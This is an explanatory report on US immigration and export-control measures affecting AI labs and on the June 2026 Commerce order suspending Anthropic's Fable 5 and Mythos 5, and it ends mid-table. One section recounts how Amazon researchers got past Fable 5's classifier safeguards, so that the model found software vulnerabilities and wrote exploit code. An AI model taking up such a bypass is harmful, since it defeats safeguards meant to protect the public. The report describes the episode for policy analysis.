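Trump's proclamation of September 19, 2025 barred new H-1B workers from entering the country for 12 months unless their employer had paid $100,000, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The government could exempt individuals, companies or whole industries, so an exemption for AI labs was possible from the start. The State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) confirmed that the rule covered only petitions filed after September 21, so people who already held H-1Bs could still travel. In October, USCIS told employers to submit either proof of payment or evidence of an exception from the Secretary of Homeland Security (*Presidential Proclamation on Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, 2025).

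In December 2025 DHS adopted the weighted lottery. Employers thus faced two new deterrents when they registered candidates in March 2026, so the 38 percent drop in registrations can't be attributed to either one alone. Justin Parsons, a partner at the immigration law firm Berry Appleman & Leiden, told Business Insider that some employers skipped the lottery while they waited to see how the rules would work.

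Figures from the White House suggest that the fee greatly reduced hiring from abroad. IANS's *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee, targets layoffs* (2026) reports the administration's statement that registrations by the largest IT outsourcing firms had fallen 92 percent since the proclamation, and that requests for consular processing, the route for workers overseas, had fallen nearly 97 percent. The lottery rule applies equally to candidates inside and outside the country, so it can't account for such a steep fall among those outside it. However, some overseas candidates may have come by other routes, and the administration has an interest in showing that its policy worked.

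On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston struck down the fee in a suit brought by 20 states, finding that it "imposes a tax on H-1B petitions without the requisite delegation by Congress". The White House replied that the president has clear authority to restrict the entry of any class of foreigners. A federal court in Washington, D.C., had upheld the fee in a separate case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, which has appealed. That ruling left the policy in place but doesn't override the Boston decision, so the government can't enforce the fee unless a higher court steps in.

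On July 24 an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend Sorokin's order (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). The judges found that the administration had not shown it was likely to prove its legal authority for the fee (Mehta, 2026, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*). The decision covers only the period of the appeal, which the government could still win.

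Trump renewed the fee anyway on September 18, nominally extending it until September 21, 2027. About two weeks later, a judge in California became the second to block it (Ramesh 2026, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*). The judge ruled on different grounds from the first, finding that the agencies had not followed the rulemaking procedures that federal law requires, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. The government would probably have to defeat both rulings to collect the fee.

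On the same day as the renewal, Trump ordered the State, Labor and Homeland Security departments to consider employers' layoffs when they handle H-1B cases. IANS reports that officials must look at whether an employer has laid off American workers in similar positions over the previous year or plans to. The requirement applies at every stage from the LCA to entry at the border, but layoffs do not automatically lead to rejection. Trump also gave the Labor Department 30 days to begin reviewing past LCA data for signs that it should take further action against sponsors.

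IANS reports that Trump justified the order by saying technology employers had cut at least 800,000 American jobs, and perhaps as many as 1.3 million, between 2022 and 2026 while seeking H-1Bs for several hundred thousand people. The order is a minor concern for an independent lab that is still growing, such as Anthropic. It could matter more to Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers, because officials could hold the parent company's layoffs against them even though their own teams may be expanding. That depends on how officials decide which American workers are in a similar position.

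DHS has proposed a separate $103,265 charge for petitions under the cap. It could be worse for labs than the original fee because it would also cover graduates already in the country on OPT. If the first fee survives in court, the two charges could total $203,265 for a worker from abroad. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Meta, asked USCIS in September to withdraw the proposal, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. By using the normal rulemaking process, DHS avoids the procedural fault that the California judge found in the first fee, but it may still have to show that Congress authorized such a large charge.

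On October 8, Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling suspended Microsoft, Adobe and six outsourcing firms from PERM, the labor certification step in most green card cases. The six were Cognizant, Capgemini, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro and HCL, according to *White House bars Microsoft from sponsoring green card applications* (Wheatley, 2026). Sonderling said Adobe faced "multiple active federal investigations". Vice President JD Vance accused Microsoft of fraud, saying it advertised jobs in obscure small-town newspapers so that no American would apply.

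Vance also said that Microsoft had cut 6,000 American jobs in a year while securing 6,200 H-1B visas and almost 3,000 green cards. The visa figure is probably mostly renewals and other filings for existing staff, because USCIS approved only 1,394 petitions for new H-1B employment at Microsoft in fiscal 2025. Microsoft did not hire those existing staff to fill the jobs it had just cut. The government could still object that Microsoft chose to keep them and let Americans go, though the totals don't show whether the two groups did similar work.

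The suspensions did not include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI, and could help those companies recruit. A Microsoft engineer in the fourth year of the H-1B's six-year limit who has not yet started PERM now has a strong reason to move to an employer that can sponsor a green card. Labs might also depend on PERM less than older companies. Ellis lists no PERM filings by xAI in 2024, 2025 or 2026, although that could be because the company is young or filed under another corporate name.

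### What is in force in December 2026

Employers registering candidates in March 2027 may face different costs from today's, because one large fee is in litigation and another is only proposed. The status of each measure below is based on the latest reports, most of them from October.

| Measure | Whom it mainly affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 payment | New H-1B workers coming from abroad | Renewed to September 2027, but court orders block collection |
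| Weighted lottery | All candidates for capped H-1Bs | In force |
| Scrutiny of layoffs | H-1B employers that have cut or plan to cut US staff | In force, with no automatic rejection |
| $103,265 fee | Petitions that count towards the cap | Proposed |
| PERM suspensions | Microsoft, Adobe and six outsourcing firms | In force |
| Online-presence reviews | H-1B visa applicants and their dependents | In force |

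The State Department reviews the online presence of every H-1B visa applicant and tells applicants to make their social media profiles public, Rahman reports. The stated aim of the reviews, which began in 2025, is to identify inadmissible applicants, including those who may threaten national security or public safety. Lab employees already in the US can avoid the review as long as they don't need a new visa, which gives them another reason not to travel.

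For a lab hiring in December 2026, the cheapest candidates are people already in the country. A transfer from another H-1B employer needs no lottery place and would avoid both large fees. A graduate on OPT can start work now but must win a place in a later lottery, and might by then cost the lab $103,265. Someone overseas needs a lottery place and a consular visa, and an appeals court could revive the $100,000 payment before the person arrives.

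### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic described two separate immigration risks in the registration document it filed on October 26, 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public. One is general, that policy changes which "restrain the flow of professional and technical talent" could make it harder to recruit and keep highly qualified employees. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company did not mention Trump or his administration directly in that context, and it referred to immigration policies in other countries as well as the US.

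The other risk is specific to Anthropic. The company said that its public statements on AI regulation and safety, and its dealings with policymakers, could bring closer government scrutiny. Its examples included investigations, licensing restrictions and "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", Rahman reports.

US securities rules require a company in this position to describe the important risks it faces. Its lawyers have good reason to make the list long, because shareholders will find it harder to sue over a loss the company warned them about. Anthropic also listed the risks that its technology could be nationalised and that someone could use Claude to create biological weapons. Listing a risk shows that the company and its lawyers thought it worth disclosing. It doesn't show that they thought it likely, and it isn't evidence that the government has planned anything.

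Investors learn very little from the general warning, since any technology company that hires abroad could make it, and Anthropic has lobbied for wider access to skilled-worker visas since at least 2023. The warning about targeted action is more informative. Few companies would tell prospective shareholders that officials may target their staff's visas in response to the company's opinions, especially when saying so could annoy those officials.

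Anthropic's recent history with the government helps explain why it did so. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop restrictions on certain military uses. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Anthropic sued, calling the government's actions "unprecedented and unlawful". The Commerce Department's June order on two of Anthropic's models relied on export law, but its effect on foreign staff resembled what the filing describes.

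There is no public evidence that immigration officials have singled out Anthropic's employees. The company described such action only as a possibility, and it would have risked misleading investors if it knew the action had already begun. The visa measures of the past year have either applied to all employers or, like the PERM suspensions, named other companies. But those suspensions show that the government is willing to cut off individual companies. A similar step against Anthropic would not need a new law, though the Labor Department would presumably have to accuse the company of breaking the program's rules, as Vance accused Microsoft.

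## How can export law control who works on a model?

Export law can restrict an employee's work because it treats showing someone controlled technology as exporting it, even when nothing leaves the building. As of December 2026, this rarely keeps a foreign researcher away from a model, since no public rule specifically requires a licence for model weights or for using a model. But the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and some model output may already be controlled technology.

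### When a conversation is an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to nearly all goods, software and technology in the United States. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sharing them requires a licence only where another part of the rules says so. This is usually because the item is on the Commerce Control List. Most items that aren't on the list can go to most countries without a licence.

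The regulations define an export as either sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. The second kind is called a deemed export. A release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology or code, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. Boston College gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples.

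In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to an item isn't a release and that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily one, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. So no release occurs if an engineer could open a controlled folder but never does. However, a colleague who hands over a password knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release needs the same authorisation as for handing over the contents.

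To find out whether a foreign colleague needs a licence, a lab has to answer these questions:

1. Do the EAR cover the information at all? They leave out published material, patents and the results of fundamental research.
2. Is it technology or source code? Object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, doesn't count for deemed exports.
3. Will the work reveal it to the colleague?
4. Which country does the colleague count as belonging to?
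5. Does this information need a licence for that country, and does an exception apply?

For people with ties to two foreign countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security generally goes by the citizenship or permanent residency they obtained most recently. A Chinese citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Canada therefore counts as Canadian.

Similar rules apply abroad. Sending technology to a lab's London office is an ordinary export to the United Kingdom. If someone there then shows it to a Chinese colleague, the regulations generally treat this as a further export from Britain to China.

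### Weights, code, interfaces and answers

Export law applies most clearly to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that they are the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review agrees that access to them is probably a release. When BIS controlled some weights in 2025, it listed them as technology instead of software, which is the best evidence of how it would classify them again. A lab could still object that weights resemble object code, since a computer runs them and a person can't read them.

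An export control on model weights would mostly affect staff, because customers send prompts to a company's servers and never receive the weights. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would apply to employees who are not citizens or permanent residents.

The deemed-export rule explicitly covers source code. It can also cover training methods, which can count as technology, whether a researcher reveals them in a meeting or in a file. Much of what AI researchers know is in published papers, which fall outside the rules, but methods that a lab keeps secret generally don't qualify for that exclusion. Even so, a lab usually needs a licence to share its code and methods only if they match an entry on the control list or BIS has imposed a special requirement.

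It is much less clear that using a model through a chat window or programming interface counts as a release. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the position that a company exports nothing when it hosts commercial software on a US server for people abroad to use, provided they cannot download the software or receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

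Those opinions concern users abroad. When an employee uses a model inside the US, nothing crosses a border, so the government would have to show that the model's technology was revealed to the employee. According to the Harvard Law Review, this is a stretch because the user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, architecture or source code.

The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs such as DeepSeek of extracting its models' capabilities this way. But Harvard Law Review points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort. This answer is convincing for ordinary use. It is less convincing for an employee who can run millions of queries and keep the results,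 though that employee would still have to train the copy.

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Rozenshtein reads the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover foreign access to hosted software. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still moving through Congress in late July. The bill is mainly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that it could also change how BIS interprets its powers over remote access to AI models.

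Just Security argues that a model's answers can be controlled technology regardless of how the rules treat its weights, for example when a user gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system. The EAR define technology as information necessary for purposes such as developing or using a controlled item, and the definition does not require a human author. Because the user reads the answer, there is little doubt that the technology in it has been released.

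This argument is sound for particular answers but doesn't justify restricting a whole model. Harvard Law Review points out that answers a model hasn't yet written offer only potential access. The EAR also don't cover an answer that merely repeats a published textbook. The hard cases are answers that combine published facts into a working design that nobody has published.

| What the employee touches | Is it a release? | Does a foreign person need a licence in December 2026? |
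|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Probably | Generally no |
| Unpublished source code and training methods | Yes, once revealed | Only if an entry on the control list fits |
| The model through an interface | Disputed, probably not | Generally no |
| An answer containing controlled information | Probably | Yes, if that information needs one for the person's country |

BIS could change any answer in the last column for a single company by letter, though its authority over use of a model through an interface would be open to challenge.

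### A licence requirement by letter

BIS usually changes its rules by publishing a regulation, but it can also privately notify a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and the requirement takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment. BIS has previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

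The power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the act authorises the President to regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department, and lets Commerce require licences. In the June letter, Commerce cited a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

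Commerce also cited an EAR provision on military-intelligence uses and users in listed countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review finds this odd because the letter covered foreign persons from all countries and didn't explain how the models could be used for military intelligence.

Commerce's procedure is also in dispute. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that the act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. His position is easier to defend if Commerce's letter was an ordinary notice to one company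 than if the department was using it to identify a new emerging technology. Commerce cited both powers, so it is unclear which it was doing.

A letter can require a licence only for something that is already an export. This limit hardly matters for weights, which probably count as technology, but it is decisive for use through an interface. Harvard Law Review argues that if reading a model's answers isn't a release of the model, Commerce had no authority to stop foreign persons in the US from using it. A company with a good case might still comply, because export violations can bring criminal as well as civil penalties. Commerce can therefore change overnight who works on a model, even if its legal position is weak.

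Anthropic had another possible defence, because the EAR exclude published software and Fable 5 was already on general release. This defence would not cover the unreleased models that many lab researchers work on. Access controls can also affect staff who never open the model themselves. Greenberg Traurig warns that a foreign employee may reach a controlled model through a coding tool or an automated agent that passes requests to it.

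### The 2025 control on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which stood for 22 months but which the government never enforced. It required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights) if they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. It also gave companies based in the US and certain allied countries a licence exception, which didn't cover exports to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

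Companies were supposed to start complying on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In May 2026, GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce hadn't finished repealing it. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both describe the rule as already rescinded when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, which was true in practice but not in law.

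Commerce's regulations still included a control on model weights when it acted against Anthropic, but it cited other powers. It had good reasons, because the administration had called the old rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and a control on weights would not have stopped customers from using the models.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the repeal official on November 19, 2026. It removed the control-list entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. The new rule is already in force, although BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. Before the repeal, the law firm Pillsbury warned that companies might be liable for exports made while the old rule was technically in effect, because the government has five years to bring a case. That risk now looks small, since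 BIS says it never enforced the old rule.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Wiley concludes that this narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. The new controls cover chips and the companies that rent them, not a lab's own researchers.

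As of December 2026, a lab therefore doesn't need a licence merely because a foreign national works with a frontier model's weights. BIS could impose that requirement on one company by letter, or on all of them by putting model weights back on the control list.

### Stricter rules for weapons data

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and the technical data behind them. They are stricter about nationality than the EAR. Releasing technical data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile. A researcher who gave up Chinese citizenship to become Canadian therefore counts as both Chinese and Canadian under the ITAR, but only as Canadian under the EAR.

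Nationality can decide whether a licence is granted, because the State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, Just Security explains. Under one ITAR provision, nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access. But the provision allows only certain transfers, and only if the organisation relies on a security clearance from the host government or screens the employee for close ties to particular countries.

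A lab can't always tell in advance whether a model's answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR. Just Security suggests keeping some employees out of tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers while letting them use the model for other work. This would be much narrower than the June directive, but it could still exclude a Chinese safety researcher from some of the most important tests of a new model.

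### Applying for a deemed-export licence

If an employee's work will give them access to information that needs an EAR licence, the employer applies to BIS. Each application covers one person, so a lab that wanted to put 30 Chinese nationals on a controlled project would need 30 applications. Officials use the résumé in each application to assess the risk that the technology will be passed on. BIS can attach conditions to an approval, such as requiring the employer to follow a technology control plan, which contains its written procedures for who may access controlled technology.

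Existing exceptions let staff who are nationals of partner countries receive certain controlled technology without a licence, but Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The licence rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or residency, so two colleagues born in the same Chinese city could face different requirements.

While the application is pending, the employer must keep the employee away from the controlled work. A release can happen in conversation as well as through files, so the employee can't attend a meeting where colleagues discuss the controlled details or receive a screenshot of them. The employee can continue with work that doesn't reveal those details. This separation could be hard to maintain on a small research team, where people share results all day.

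### One evaluation, three employees

Suppose an evaluator at a lab in San Francisco is testing whether an unreleased model could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. The evaluator puts 200 questions to the model through an internal interface, then reads and scores the answers, but never sees the weights. Such a test could plausibly turn up controlled information. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in mid-2025 that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts.

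In this example, one answer contains unpublished production details, and sharing them requires an EAR licence for China but not for Canada. A US citizen can run the whole test, because showing the details to a citizen in the United States is not an export. Forwarding the answer to a foreign colleague, however, would be a release.

A Canadian on an O-1 visa can also run the test. Reading the answer is a deemed export to Canada, which needs no licence under this assumption.

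If the evaluator is a Chinese national on an H-1B, letting them read the same answer is a deemed export to China. The lab would need a licence before the test began, because nobody knows which of the 200 answers will contain the details until someone has read them. If the evaluator received a green card the next day, the lab could drop the licence application and let them run the test.

The results change if the controlled answer contains weapons data instead, or if BIS has sent the lab a letter covering the whole model.

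| Evaluator | All answers harmless | One answer needs an EAR licence for China | One answer contains ITAR weapons data | BIS letter covers the model for all foreign persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | May run the test | May run the test | May run the test | May run the test |
| Canadian on an O-1 | May run the test | May run the test | Needs State Department approval or an exemption | Needs a licence |
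| Chinese national on an H-1B | May run the test | Needs a licence | State Department policy is to refuse | Needs a licence |

The last column uses the government's likely reading of the letter, though the lab could dispute whether the letter lawfully applies to someone who only reads answers. Under such a letter, the Canadian and the Chinese national would both need a licence, even for a test that produced nothing dangerous. If the Canadian had once been a Chinese citizen, the EAR column would stay the same, but the State Department could refuse access to the weapons data under its policy on China.

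## What happened when the US barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later Commerce let the company's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the requirement. The government seems to have worried mainly that outsiders could get past Fable 5's safeguards. There is no public sign that officials suspected Anthropic's foreign employees, who probably lost access because Commerce wrote the order so broadly.

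### The ban that industry kept out of the June order

Just Security, citing the technology news site The Information, reports that members of the administration had already floated barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. AI companies objected, and President Trump left the idea out of his June 2 executive order on AI. It isn't clear how far the proposal got. In a memorandum a few days after the order, Trump told agencies to help willing labs secure their models, including by vetting staff, which suggests that he expected the labs to keep employing foreigners.

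The June 2 order set up a voluntary system. Developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early, according to S&P Global. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had made sure the order avoided a licensing regime, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the order gave Commerce only a consultative role in developing the classified tests. Ten days after the order, Commerce used export law to impose a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic.

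### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest protections the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5's protections included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that look like hacking.

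Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past these safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

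The two sides disagree about what happened next. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. An administration official gave Axios a similar account. But the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Both accounts could be true if officials approved the model and then changed their minds when they saw Amazon's findings.

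It is also unclear how long Anthropic had to respond. The Reuters report implies that the administration first contacted the company about the problem on June 12, the day of the letter. If so, Anthropic had at most a few hours to fix the flaw or withdraw the model voluntarily. In the letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published on June 18, four House members asked Commerce when it first raised its concerns and whether it gave the company a chance to remedy them.

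### Lutnick's letter

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. He threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

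Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026) reports that the requirement covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the US. Anthropic's engineers on work visas therefore needed a licence, while employees with green cards did not.

Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences through Commerce's online portal, but each person would have needed a separate application, so it might have had to submit several hundred for its researchers alone. The House members also had to ask what criteria Commerce would use to grant a licence and how long a decision would take.

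### What worried the government

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. The official who spoke to Axios said another company had claimed to "jailbreak" Mythos, or bypass its safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

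These concerns call for different remedies. A better classifier would stop the jailbreak, but it would not help agencies protect their own computers or affect which partners get Mythos. None of them explains why a Canadian researcher at Anthropic's offices should lose access. An employee who already works with Mythos 5 does not need to get around Fable 5's safeguards.

The two sides also describe the jailbreak differently. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

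Anthropic later reported that GPT-5.5, its own Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from China. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large financial interest in the result.

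The government hasn't published its own evidence. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the assessment work is done elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and pointed to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both Fable 5's original safeguards, which had prompted the order, and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

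Still, nobody could be sure on June 12 how far the bypass went. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and a wider bypass could have given that ability to Fable 5's users. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical argument later. The risk is a good reason to act quickly but a weaker one for barring only foreign nationals, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

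### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic said the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The company had less than 90 minutes to remove the models, according to NDTV's summary of a New York Times report.

Anthropic would have needed to know each user's location and immigration status to work out who needed a licence. A French engineer in New York needed one if she was on a work visa, but not if she held a green card. On a strict reading of Lutnick's wording, an American using Fable 5 from Paris also needed one, because the rule covered every foreign destination. An internet address gives a rough location but does not show immigration status. A US passport proves citizenship, but Anthropic would also have had to check green cards and the papers of refugees and people with asylum, and to stop users from sharing accounts.

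Corporate customers would have been even harder to check. A company with 5,000 employees on one contract would have had to verify the nationality of every employee and contractor. When a customer builds its own app on Fable 5, Anthropic may never learn who uses the app.

Even a good status check would have left Anthropic exposed to export violations. The company said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If, for example, 50 million foreign users tried to pass the check and it wrongly cleared one in a thousand, 50,000 people would get through, and each could count as a violation.

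Anthropic could have sorted its own employees much more easily, since US employers must verify every new hire's right to work. The order barred the company's foreign staff from using the models, but not employees who were citizens or green card holders. Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude some of the people who could fix the problem.

The US restriction was easy to enforce, though only by cutting off Americans too. Customers used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through servers, and Anthropic cut them off by midnight. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That is a strong objection to controlling software that anyone can copy, but it applies less to models that customers use through servers.

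### Could either side have done less?

Anthropic had little choice that Friday evening. With more time, it might have reopened the models to American organisations that could restrict access to citizens and green card holders inside the country, as defence contractors already do with sensitive technology. This would have restored service to some large customers, but not to ordinary subscribers or most foreign staff.

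Reddie suggests in passing that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Cutting off every customer put more pressure on the government than cutting off only foreigners would have. But most companies would probably have done the same, given so little time and the threat of prosecution.

Commerce could have exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the start, as it did for Mythos 5 two weeks later with a single clause. It could have limited the order to people from the countries named in the military-intelligence provision it cited, such as China and Russia. Anthropic would still have had to sort its users by nationality, but a British or Canadian researcher at the company could have kept working. Commerce could also have given Anthropic a few days to fix the flaw, though someone might have exploited it in the meantime.

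Officials may have chosen such broad wording because they wanted the model withdrawn. Export law doesn't let Commerce recall a product from American customers in the United States. A licence requirement for every foreign person had nearly the same effect, because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign persons. Sacks's account, in which the administration first asked the company to fix or pull the model, fits this explanation. But no official appears to have confirmed the explanation, and Commerce may not have thought through how the order would work.

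### How staff, rivals and allies reacted

The order worried other labs because it covered employees. *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (The State of AI, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, addressed the order with staff over the weekend. He told them the company had argued forcefully to the government that American leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. He added that much about the situation was still unknown. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. This somewhat reassured OpenAI but strengthened the suspicion that the administration was singling out Anthropic.

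The administration had already been in a dispute with Anthropic for several months over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have dropped the company. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would ban the British from using American models.

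Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said the company had described its product as a munition until a government believed it. This is partly true, since Anthropic had called an earlier version of Mythos too dangerous to release widely. But it had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch.

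Anthropic's employees struggled to find out what was going on. NDTV reports that managers changed their explanations several times. Some workers first heard from managers that foreign companies could gain access to the models, and others later heard about a serious security flaw. One employee asked colleagues, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Another wondered whether the government wanted the company to exist at all.

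By June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter against the restrictions. Within days, more than 150 had signed. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China.

Allied governments were more concerned about losing access themselves. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney cited the shutdown before the G7 summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", according to The State of AI. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory".

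Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which removed most of what the company wanted the court to undo, so a judge may never decide whether using a model counts as an export.

### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, first online and then in person at the Commerce Department on June 15. During the talks, the company trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

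On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5, without a licence, to more than 100 American companies and government agencies on an approved list. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the scope of the licence requirement.

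The letter did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 but still needed a licence to use Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. This makes little sense as a precaution against employees, and more sense if Commerce was deciding how widely each product should spread and had included staff only incidentally.

On June 30 Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", Fox Business reports. Neither model required a licence any longer, including for deemed exports to foreign staff. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a vague phrase.

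| Period | Fable 5 customers | Mythos 5 customers | Anthropic's foreign-person staff |
|---|---|---|---|
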